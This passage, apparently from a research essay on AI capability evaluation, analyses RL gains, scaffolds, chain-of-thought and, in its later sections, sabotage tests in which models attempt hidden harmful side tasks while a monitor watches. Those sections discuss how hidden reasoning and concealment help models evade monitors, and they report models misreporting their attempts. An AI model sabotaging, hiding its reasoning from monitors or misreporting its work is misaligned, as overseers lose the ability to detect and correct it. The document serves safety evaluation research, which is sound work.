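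This is a preprint by one author, and a language model did some of the checking. All 20 trained models started from models that already reasoned at length before answering, so they may have had less to gain. The main physics set left out problems that a similar base model never solved, which would tend to hide reach. But reach was also small, at most 1.8 points, on a harder set without that filter.

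Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose score on 120 contest problems rose from 10% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. To find where in an answer the gain came from, they had the base model answer the same problems but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These insertions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

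Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. That word is unlikely to have added any mathematical skill, so it probably steered the base model toward a more careful way of working that it was already capable of.

The later choices are harder to classify. In an answer of about 6,200 tokens, 4% is roughly 250 borrowed tokens, which could be enough to change the approach several times. When the researchers used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. The base model could carry out most of each solution, but it needed help choosing the approach.

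They also tried making the base model favor its most probable answers more strongly, but this gave no consistent improvement on the contest problems. So if training selects existing solutions, it must sometimes select ones that the base model is unlikely to produce.

### Is a rare success a skill?

A model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. On a question with four options, random guessing gives a pass@k of 1 − 0.75<sup>*k*</sup>, which is about 99% at 16 attempts. Problems that need a precise number or a working program are much harder to guess.

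Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to problems it rarely solved. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, at least one correct solution had valid reasoning. The same was true for five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. So most of these problems were within the base model's ability, though the checks covered few problems and one valid solution doesn't show how many of the other correct answers were lucky.

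Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that training often doesn't turn rare successes into reliable ones. They studied mathematics problems that small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. The models answered many of these problems correctly at times during training and were rewarded for it, yet still solved them less than 10% of the time at the end. In the smallest model, this was true of 30% of the difficult problems, while about 26% improved as expected.

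Neither a steady supply of correct attempts nor fine-tuning on another model's correct solutions fixed this. The reasoning behind correct answers to these problems was often incoherent or wrong. Chen and colleagues also found that the weight changes that would make these answers more likely had little in common with the changes that helped on other problems. A correct final answer can therefore be poor evidence that the model has a skill that training could strengthen.

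The number of attempts also needs a limit because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution to anything. They consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic, but that depends on who has to make the attempts and whether they can recognize a success.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts, so it needs about 3,500 attempts for an even chance of success. If a program can check each answer quickly, someone could use the model to solve the problem. If an expert has to spend an hour on each answer, the model is useless for this. If there is no way to check the answers, nobody can tell the right one from the 4,999 wrong ones. Reporting the success rate and the effort needed to check answers would be more informative than saying that the model "can" solve the problem.

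Training can make a model succeed far more often without adding a new solution. If it raises the success rate from one in 5,000 to nine in ten, nobody needs to generate thousands of answers or check them. Even if the solution was there before training, as the selection view holds, the trained model would be far more useful, or far more dangerous.

### Choosing the best of many scaffolds

A red team can also optimize without training, by trying many prompts or scaffolds and keeping the one that scores highest. This selection inflates the score, apart from anything a good scaffold contributes.

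Suppose a red team tries 20 scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, and the model has a 30% chance of success on every task with every scaffold. None of the scaffolds is better than any other. But a score based on 50 tasks is uncertain, with a standard deviation of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate. The best scaffold should therefore score about

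30% + 1.9 × 6.5% ≈ 42%

The chance that at least one scaffold reaches 40% is about 83%. A team that reported only the best-scoring scaffold would seem to have improved the model by 12 points, but it would only have picked the luckiest result.

With 500 tasks, the same procedure would give about 34%, because luck affects scores less on larger tests. The inflation is also smaller if the scaffolds tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions an actual comparison in which the ranking changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500.

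Usually some scaffolds are better than others. Suppose their true success rates vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points. We would then expect the top-scoring scaffold to score about 45% on the 50 tasks, while its true success rate would be about 36%. The search has found a better scaffold, but the score overstates the improvement by a factor of about two and a half.

To find the winner's real success rate, the team needs to test it on tasks that weren't used to choose it. In the first example, its expected score would fall back to 30%. The new set also has to be fairly large, since a second test with 50 tasks would be as uncertain as the first. With 200 tasks, the standard deviation is about 3.2 points.

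If the team sees the new score, adjusts the scaffold and tests it on the same tasks again, those tasks are no longer fresh. Tasks used to choose the best version of a model during training aren't fresh either. Zhang, Lu and colleagues chose their version using a separate set of problems, so the choice couldn't inflate their contest scores.

The inflation is much worse if the team counts a task as solved when any scaffold solves it. With 20 scaffolds that each have a 30% chance of solving a task, the expected score is 1 − 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or 99.9%. This is effectively pass@20, which may be a reasonable measure of what the model could do with many attempts, but it isn't the success rate of any system the team has built.

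### What carries over to red teams

None of these experiments trained a model to evade its overseers, so applying them to red teams requires inference. Subversion probably meets the conditions for adding capability better than contest mathematics does. Training data contains a lot of programming, planning and writing, but probably few complete examples of combining them to carry out a hidden task under monitoring. A model that occasionally succeeds at this may be at the edge of its competence, where Zhang, Neubig and Yue found real gains.

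Sabotage tasks can have many steps, so a modest improvement at each step might turn a model that practically never succeeds into one that often does. Reassuring a developer that training had only selected existing skills would then be misleading. But some of the gain could come from the model finishing more of the ordinary work or being more willing to attempt the harmful task. An evaluator should measure these separately before concluding that the model has become better at subversion.

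The reward may also give the model new knowledge. A trainer who rewards a model for getting past a particular monitor gives it information about that monitor's weaknesses, even without explaining them. If the model learns only those weaknesses, its score should fall when the red team switches to a different monitor. A fair test would therefore need new tasks and, if the claim is about evading oversight in general, a monitor that wasn't used in training.

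Pass@k is harder to apply to subversion because a failed attempt can have consequences. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, a 10% chance of being caught, and otherwise no effect. If being caught ends the attempts, the model's chance of succeeding first is at most 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%, however many attempts it makes. Pass@64, which ignores the risk of being caught, would be 73%. A red team can use the higher figure to confirm that there are successful attempts for training to reinforce, but the lower one is closer to what the untrained model could achieve against a monitor that has to catch it only once.

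## Do scratchpads, tools and scaffolds add ability?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but a scratchpad or scaffold does not. Any improvement from a scratchpad or scaffold must therefore come from the model using the same weights for longer, or from something outside the model. Neither source necessarily contains any skill, though what is outside the model sometimes contains a lot.

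### Why writing steps down is extra computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. To produce one token, the model passes the text so far through each layer once. A longer prompt gives each layer more text to process but doesn't add layers, so the model can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it outputs a token.

Each token a model writes becomes input for its next pass, so a model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning can carry a calculation through 500 passes instead of one. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

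Suppose a model has to decide whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. With a scratchpad, it can go through 1, 0, 1, 1 and write the running answer after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd, so that each step is only a small update to the one before.

A transformer can in principle tell in a single pass whether a long string has an odd number of 1s, by counting all the 1s at once and then checking whether the total is odd. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is provably impossible in a single pass only if the transformer stores its numbers with the same small number of bits however long the input is.

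Counting doesn't help when order matters. Imagine five cups in a row. Move X takes the cup in place one to place two, two to three and three to one. Move Y does the same with places three, four and five.

| Move | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| X | C A B D E |
| Y | C A E B D |
| Y | C A D E B |
| X | D C A E B |

X followed by Y gives C A E B D, while Y followed by X gives E A B C D, so knowing how many times each move occurred isn't enough to find the final arrangement. The two moves can produce 60 arrangements, so a random guess is right about 1.7% of the time. The task is easy for a transformer that writes one line per move, but if a standard conjecture in computer science is true, no transformer can be trained to do it in a single pass for lists of moves of every length.

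### The theorem and its assumptions

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add. Let *n* be the length of the input and *t*(*n*) the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve this way. They proved that

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

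TIME and SPACE refer to a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer. The left half means that some transformer can do in *t*(*n*) written steps whatever a Turing machine can do in about that many steps. The right half means that a transformer limited to *t*(*n*) steps can't solve any problem that needs more memory than roughly *t*(*n*) + log *n*.

| Written steps | For *n* = 1,000, roughly | What transformers can solve |
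|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| log *n* | 10 | At most slightly more |
| *n* | 1,000 | Any problem that needs only a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| *n*<sup>2</sup> | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in *n* | – | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

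The proof for the third row follows the cup table. At each step, the transformer reads the arrangement it just wrote, uses its attention heads to find the next move in the prompt, and writes the new arrangement.

The result assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length. To prove what transformers can do, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly generalized version of the step that rescales numbers between layers. Their limits on what transformers can do hold without these changes. The claim that a single pass can't handle the cups relies on the conjecture TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup>, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. It roughly means that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't do everything that circuits can do when their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the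 input length.

The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length. For lists of exactly ten moves, a big enough network could store every answer. Even if a transformer that solves a problem exists, training may not find it, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the cup puzzle in which any of the 60 rearrangements can be a move. Models that wrote down the running result solved every list of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced those notes with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, no better than guessing.

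They also trained models to track the arrangement without notes. A two-layer model could follow about 8 moves, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. So extra layers raise the limit but don't remove it.

Models can in theory solve a related puzzle in a single pass, but without a scratchpad they got only a quarter of the answers right at 128 moves, because they hadn't learned the solution in training. Failure without a scratchpad is therefore weak evidence that a task is impossible without one.

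Like the notepad in the chess puzzle, the scratchpad adds ability to a network that would otherwise answer in one pass, but it doesn't bring in any skill from outside.

### What models can do without writing anything

He and colleagues also had four publicly available models (1.5 to 32 billion weights) answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. This lowered accuracy on mathematics tests by 52 to 82 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models still solved 13% to 33%.

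The researchers then gave the largest model only part of its own reasoning. With the first half, it solved 33% of the AIME 2024 contest problems, and the right answer appeared in that half for 38% of them. So the model seems to have done most of the problem-solving while writing its reasoning, and mainly copied out the result in the final pass.

The fixed number of layers can't explain the whole loss. Related models failed a worded version of the cup puzzle without notes even when it had only four moves, and did just as badly on versions that one pass can solve in theory. They had learned to reason in writing, so being told to answer immediately may also have been unfamiliar to them.

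*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarizes a broader set of measurements from their paper *Think Fast* (2026). They and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing. For each model, they estimated how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

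For GPT-5.5, the figure was about three minutes. It has doubled roughly every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Earlier work on software tasks, where models could reason in writing, found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

Another language model estimated the human times for some of the benchmarks, and some questions test memory more than reasoning. Ward and colleagues also regard their figures as a lower bound, because a model trained to reason at length may not perform at its best when forced to give a short answer. The results of He and colleagues may be too low for the same reason.

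Extra tokens before an answer can help a model even if they contain no information about the problem. When Redwood Research made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, it got 45% right. With a string of counting numbers before the answer, it got 51%. The numbers give each layer more positions to compute at in parallel, but they don't provide the step-by-step depth that the cup puzzle needs.

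Models released before 2024 gained nothing from such filler. In tests that required models to link two or three facts, Redwood Research again found large gains only for the most capable models. The filler gave no model any useful information, so the newer models' ability to benefit from it must have come from their training.

### Access, computing and content

A scaffold can raise a model's score in three ways. It can give the model access to things outside its weights, such as files, tools and a record of what it did earlier. It can give the model more compute by letting it work longer or start again. It can also supply someone's knowledge of how to do the task.

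Suppose a model has to find out why an online shop's checkout page is slow. A scaffold could give the model access to the server's logs and a file for notes. It could allow more computing, such as six hours instead of ten minutes, or five fresh attempts. It could also supply content, such as an instruction to look for a database query that runs once for every item in the basket and replace it with a single query for the whole basket. Only the instruction contains expertise in fixing slow websites, so only it clearly brings in skill from the scaffold's designer.

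Giving a model access to a tool can also add skill if the tool does the hard part, as the engine did in the chess puzzle. But a bare programming environment contains no knowledge of chess, so if the model uses it to write a chess engine, the chess knowledge came from the model.

Extra computing can also bring in information. If a model makes five attempts and a grader with the answer key chooses which one to keep, the result depends on knowledge the model didn't have. If the model chooses, the result depends on its own judgment.

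We can't say which kind of contribution produced GPT-4's small gain from better scaffolding in METR's 2024 experiment. The tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images gave the model more access. Generating several possible actions at each step used more computing. The scoring model that chose among those actions contributed content, because it had learned from 8,947 human ratings of actions. METR introduced the last two at the same time.

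Scaffolds can also make a model perform worse. METR tried AutoGPT and an agent based on LangChain, both popular open-source scaffolds at the time. GPT-4 did noticeably worse with either one than with METR's simplest scaffold, which had a short prompt and could only run commands and Python code. An evaluator who used one of the popular scaffolds might have underestimated the model, and switching to the simple one would then have improved the results without adding any skill.

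METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and GPT-4's success rate had stopped rising by that limit. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. But METR had chosen tasks whose difficulty suited the agents of that time, and in some cases kept a group of tasks only if a related model had solved at least one. This selection could exaggerate the differences between agents. The result is also little evidence of how later models would use a much larger budget.

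### What a bigger budget buys

In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested later models with far more computing. Its main evidence about task length comes from cybersecurity puzzles. AISI measured task length by the time a skilled human needs, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about two hours to about 14 hours.

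Models solved about 8% of the puzzles only when they had a budget of at least ten million tokens. In a longer simulation, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million. Under METR's old limit of 500,000 tokens, the models would have appeared unable to do any of these tasks.

Much of this comes from experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on tasks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Every model used the same simple scaffold and ran each task five times under each set of rules. The budgets were between 5 million and 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times what these benchmarks usually allow.

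When a run got too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run. Under one set of rules, it found out whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. Under the other, it found out only that the scaffold had saved its answer.

That comparison separates the effect of computing from the effect of knowing whether an answer was right. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark. Finding out whether an answer was right helped most on expert-knowledge questions and on one of the two programming tests, where it could guide the search for a better answer. In the cybersecurity tests, the models always found out whether they had succeeded, so the rise from two hours to 14 was measured in models that had a reliable success signal. An intruder looking for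 a hidden password has such a signal, since they can test the password, but someone trying to give good medical advice usually doesn't.

The team also compared one long run with several shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Separate runs helped most on questions that the model answered without tools, and least on tasks where its changes to the environment, such as edits to files, persisted. On those tasks, the model seems to benefit from building on its earlier work. If extra tokens only gave the model more chances to succeed, dividing them among separate runs should work about as well on every kind of task.

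More computing didn't always help. On a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model had stopped improving within the usual budget.

Newer models gained more from the same extra budget than older ones. Like the check that gives a weaker model the same help, this suggests the long run itself didn't supply the skill. In an earlier post, AISI explained that many previous models soon stopped improving because they lost track of what they had done, didn't recover from mistakes and planned poorly, so a bigger budget helped them little.

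So a long run gives a capable model time to use skills it already has, including noticing and fixing its own errors. A score from a short run can miss those skills completely. It can also understate progress between models. AISI's estimate of how quickly the best models had improved over the past year was about 60% higher with the larger budget.

### The same model with two kinds of memory

The clearest recent example of a scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans.

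In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from tests with two different scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning between requests and condensed it when it got too long.

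ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
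| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores are the best from each harness and come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the Adapter harness added 36 to 81 points. The gain came from access to memory. It can't have come from more computing, because the Adapter was cheaper at every effort level, and Astra used 49% fewer tokens with it on the games it solved with both harnesses at the same effort level. Neither harness told Astra how to play.

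The cup puzzle shows why memory matters. If someone erased the running arrangement after every move and left only the list of moves, the model would have to start again from A B C D E each time, and each restart would take longer than the one before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes much the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its oldest actions too. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

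OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction in its own runs with Astra. In the Standard column, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, which is odd but may fit with this effect. Perhaps, with private reasoning turned off, it put more of its thinking into the visible notes that the harness kept. ARC Prize doesn't report testing this.

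TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It adds that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

The correction is right, but the title goes too far. If the harness had produced the score, Sol should have scored about as high with similar memory, but it reached only 38.3%. The comparison is rough because Sol was tested on the public games and Astra's scores are for a private set, but a 60-point gap is hard to explain unless the models themselves differ.

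Whether the Adapter harness adds ability or the Standard harness takes it away depends on which one we treat as normal. OpenAI says it keeps its models' reasoning both in training and in its own products, so the higher Adapter score is the better guide to what those products can do. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers' models because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

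ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize rightly says that such results reflect the model and its tools together, but here Astra wrote the tools itself and the harness provided a place to run them.

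### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Later models can do some things unaided that earlier models needed help with. When METR tested the raw version of GPT-4, it put a demonstration in the prompt to show the model how an agent behaves. The versions that OpenAI had trained further didn't need that demonstration.

Ward and colleagues found a similar change in written reasoning. They measured the difficulty of each question by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older model, used in a successful attempt. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 had about an even chance of answering questions that took o3-mini 1,500 tokens. This is consistent with the theorem on single passes. Each model is limited in what it can compute in one pass, but a later model may have more layers or may have learned to reach the answer in fewer steps.

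On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes, while Sol scored 38.3% with its reasoning kept. They played different games, but Sol's official score was lower than its score on the public set with the official harness, so Astra probably didn't have the easier games. Astra also invented a shorthand in its notes for objects, rules and plans, a kind of notation that a designer might once have supplied.

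These examples mostly concern content, which plausibly matters less as models learn more. The gains from access and computing haven't shrunk similarly. Extra tokens help newer models more than older ones. A scaffold that discards a model's plans also does more harm when those plans are good, and even Astra, at maximum effort, gained 36 points from better memory.

A later model's unaided success doesn't show that the earlier model had the skill. A developer may have trained the later model on successful runs by scaffolded models, which would have taught it some of what a designer once wrote into a prompt.

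Gains in percentage points also shrink as scores approach 100%, even when a scaffold removes the same share of failures. A scaffold that prevents half of all failures raises a score from 20% to 60%, but from 90% only to 95%. An evaluator comparing old and new models should therefore report the share of failures removed as well as the change in points.

Credit for a gain is also hard to divide when the additions depend on each other. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of tasks with a bare scaffold, 15% with memory, 12% with a long budget and 50% with both. If the evaluator adds memory first, memory seems to contribute 5 points and the budget 35. If the budget comes first, it seems to contribute 2 points and memory 38. Neither division is correct, because a long run helps much only if the model remembers what it did. The evaluator should report all four scores.

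Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment across several generations of models, with task-specific advice as a third factor. McFadyen and colleagues kept the scaffold simple and varied the budget and the feedback, so their results don't show how much expert advice would have added. Researchers could test this by giving an old and a new model the same tools, memory and budget, with and without the advice. If only the old model needed the advice to succeed, the new one must already have contained that information or been able to derive it.

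## How do private reasoning and supplied plans affect sabotage scores?

In most tests, a scratchpad can raise a model's score only by helping it do the task, but in a sabotage evaluation, a hidden scratchpad can also raise the score by keeping evidence from the monitor. Someone who sees only the final score can't tell how much each effect contributed, and supplied plans cause a similar problem.

### Three things have to go right

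SHADE-Arena is a set of simulated workplaces for sabotage evaluations. Anthropic announced it in June 2025 with 17 ordinary tasks, each paired with a harmful side task. Each pair took about 25 steps on average. A second model, which didn't know about the side tasks, read the record of each run and gave it a suspicion score out of 100. A run counted as successful sabotage only if the model being tested completed both tasks and kept the suspicion score below 80.

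The overall score is therefore a product of three rates:

score = P(main task done) × P(side task done | main task done) × P(not flagged | both done)

A model that did each of the two tasks 70% of the time and escaped the monitor 70% of the time would score only 34%. A model that did each task 90% of the time but escaped the monitor only 42% of the time would also score 34%. The two models would need very different safeguards despite having the same score.

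In the 2025 tests, no model scored above 30%, and success depended heavily on reasoning that the monitor couldn't read. Many of the failures had nothing to do with the monitor, such as when models skipped parts of the work, misunderstood the side task or claimed to have attempted it when they hadn't. Anthropic reported that the strongest models did the side task without being caught almost 60% of the time. If so, they must often have succeeded at the sabotage but failed at the ordinary job.

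The last rate depends on the monitor as well as on the model it watches. To catch 80% of the side tasks, the best monitor in those tests would also have flagged more than 20% of innocent runs. A developer who couldn't tolerate that many false alarms would have to make the monitor less sensitive, and the same runs would then produce a higher sabotage score.

Anthropic's more recent scores leave out the main task. They count the runs in which the model completes the side task and the monitor doesn't flag it. These scores are easier to break down, but they may overstate how much sabotage would go unnoticed in practice, because a user might investigate if the ordinary work didn't get done.

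### Two effects of a hidden scratchpad

Suppose a red team uses this simpler score. At first the model has no scratchpad, so the monitor can read anything the model writes while it works. Then the team gives the model a scratchpad that the monitor can't read.

| Condition | Side task completed | Completed side tasks not flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scratchpad | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Hidden scratchpad | 40% | 75% | 30% |

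The score triples and completion doubles. The increase in completion reflects a gain in skill, because the model used the extra computation to do something it usually couldn't do before.

The change from 50% to 75% is harder to interpret. The model may have used the scratchpad to plan more carefully and do the side task less conspicuously, which would also count as skill. Or it may have acted exactly as before, while remarks that used to appear in its messages went into the scratchpad, where the monitor couldn't see them. In that case, the score rose because the red team gave the monitor less to read, and the model is no better at deception than it was.

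If only completion had changed, the score would have been 40% × 50% = 20%. If only the share of unflagged side tasks had changed, it would have been 20% × 75% = 15%. These gains of 10 and 5 points leave 5 of the 20 points unexplained, because each change raises the score more when the other has also happened. It's better to report both rates than to divide the total gain between them.

A third condition, in which the model has a scratchpad that the monitor can read, helps to separate the two effects:

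| Condition | Side task completed | Completed side tasks not flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Reasoning that the monitor reads | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Reasoning that the monitor doesn't read | 40% | 75% | 30% |

In this example, the model completes the side task equally often in the last two rows, so the 14-point difference in score comes from what the monitor could see. In the first two rows, reasoning doubles the completion rate but also gives the monitor more evidence, so the score rises by only 6 points. An evaluator who compared only those two scores would underestimate how much reasoning helped the model complete the side task.

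Real models may not reason in the same way in the last two conditions. When Anthropic let the monitor read the models' reasoning in 2025, it told the models this to see whether they would avoid mentioning the side task. A model that is trying not to mention what it is doing may also plan less well. The red team can avoid this problem by having the monitor judge the same finished runs twice, once with the reasoning and once without it. The model's work is then identical, so any difference in the verdicts must come from whether the monitor saw the reasoning.

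The team could test whether reasoning made the model less conspicuous by comparing runs with and without reasoning while showing the monitor only the model's actions. If the monitor still missed more of the side tasks in the runs with reasoning, the model must have acted differently, and moving its remarks into private reasoning couldn't explain the whole improvement.

### What the published scores allow

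Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, includes all three conditions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on 24 SHADE-Arena tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor. It also used part of LinuxArena, in which a model does software or administration work on a real Linux machine and again has a harmful side task. In the setting Anthropic calls "extended thinking", the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

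| Test | Extended thinking | Can the monitor read the reasoning? | Side task done and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Off | Yes, if there is any | 16–17% |
| SHADE-Arena | On | Yes | 16–17% |
| SHADE-Arena | On | No | About 25% |
| LinuxArena | Off | Yes, if there is any | About 22% |
| LinuxArena | On | Yes | 13% |

On SHADE-Arena, extended thinking seems to have made no difference, while hiding the reasoning added eight or nine points. For several reasons, these results don't establish that the hidden scratchpad helped only by concealing evidence.

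Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning when its reasoning was visible, even at the highest setting. Turning thinking on or off therefore hardly changed the amount of reasoning, so the comparison can't show what a lot of reasoning would have added. Anthropic tried many prompts and reported the best result separately for each condition. The prompt that worked best with hidden reasoning may have led the model to reason much more, in which case some of the eight or nine points came from the extra computation.

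Anthropic doesn't give numerical completion rates for SHADE-Arena either. It reports that completion was virtually unchanged whether the model had visible reasoning or none, but this comparison leaves out hidden reasoning, the condition that matters most here. The sabotage score gives only a minimum for the completion rate. If 25% of runs ended in undetected sabotage, the model must have completed the side task in at least 25% of runs. It could have completed it in 30% and usually escaped notice, or in 80% and usually been caught.

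The difference is also small for a test with 24 tasks. If two tasks went from never succeeding to always succeeding, the score would change by about eight points. Anthropic's margins of error account for random variation between attempts but not for the choice of tasks, so a different set of 24 might have given a noticeably different gap.

The LinuxArena results include one completion rate. With extended thinking off, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half of its attempts. Dividing the score by that rate gives

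0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44

so the monitor missed roughly 44% of the completed side tasks. For this test, then, we know that the model failed about as often at the side task as it succeeded, and that the monitor caught slightly more than half of what it completed.

Mythos 5.1's LinuxArena score fell from 22% to 13% with extended thinking. Thinking seems unlikely to have made the model worse at administering a computer, since written reasoning usually helps models do a task. A more plausible explanation is that the monitor had more to read. However, the two scores also come from different prompts, and Anthropic gives no completion rate for the lower one.

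### Some models give less away

How much a monitor learns from visible reasoning also depends on the model. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 revealed the side task in its reasoning in every example Anthropic studied, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often keep it out when told to. Mentioning the side task less often is a skill, even though it partly consists of leaving things out.

This skill seems to account for much of the difference between some later models. *Covert Capabilities*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored about 4–5% on SHADE-Arena with visible reasoning, compared with 0–3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the models performed similarly with a hidden scratchpad, so Mythos Preview was apparently no better at the side tasks themselves. When the monitor could read the models' reasoning, Mythos Preview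 scored higher because the other models mentioned the side task in theirs.

Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that extended thinking used to make earlier Claude models fail by mentioning the side task, and that Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic listed sabotage concealment among the areas where it had seen an increase.

A model with a hidden scratchpad can reason about sabotage without having to disguise that reasoning from the monitor. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how well it can deceive a monitor that reads everything, but a reasonable measure of what it could do if the monitor couldn't see its reasoning. Anthropic describes the hidden-scratchpad condition as an upper bound that favors the model.

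### Carrying out a plan and coming up with one

A supplied plan can raise both completion and the share of side tasks that go unflagged. It replaces work the model would otherwise have had to do, though it doesn't hide anything the model would otherwise have written from the monitor. As with the first move in the chess puzzle, success shows only that the model can carry out the plan.

If a model succeeds only when it has a workable plan, then

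unaided success = P(devises a workable plan) × P(carries it out | has a workable plan)

Suppose a model succeeds on 12% of attempts by itself and on 60% with the red team's plan. If it carries out its own workable plans as well as the team's, it devises one on 12 / 60 = 20% of attempts, so it mainly lacks a strategy. Another model that improves only from 12% to 15% with the same plan lacks something else, perhaps the ability to use its tools reliably.

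But a model may find its own plans easier to follow than someone else's. If it carries out its own workable plans 80% of the time, the same 12% means it devises one on only 15% of attempts. Anthropic's 2025 results support this concern. Hints toward more complex sabotage strategies sometimes helped models but often made them do worse. Some models couldn't manage the more complicated task, and some left obvious evidence in their reasoning.

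A low score with a supplied plan is therefore weak evidence that a model can't carry out sabotage. The plan may have been too hard to follow, and the model might do better with a simpler plan of its own. Testing it with and without the supplied plan would show whether it does, and the higher score would be the better guide to what it can carry out.

To measure planning separately from execution, a red team could have a model write plans without carrying them out, then give those plans and the team's own plans to fresh copies of the model. If the copies do equally well with both sets, the model can devise strategies about as well as the team can. Giving both sets to a different model would also show how much the result depends on which model carries them out. Anthropic's published SHADE-Arena scores don't include a comparison like this.

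The September system card reports a related test using a harmless action, which Anthropic told models to take in 1% of their runs. When the prompt included a procedure for this, Mythos 5.1 sometimes took the action, but in less than 1% of runs. When it had to devise its own procedure, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts, while following the instruction would have meant taking it about 40 times. None of the other models Anthropic tested this way took the action either.

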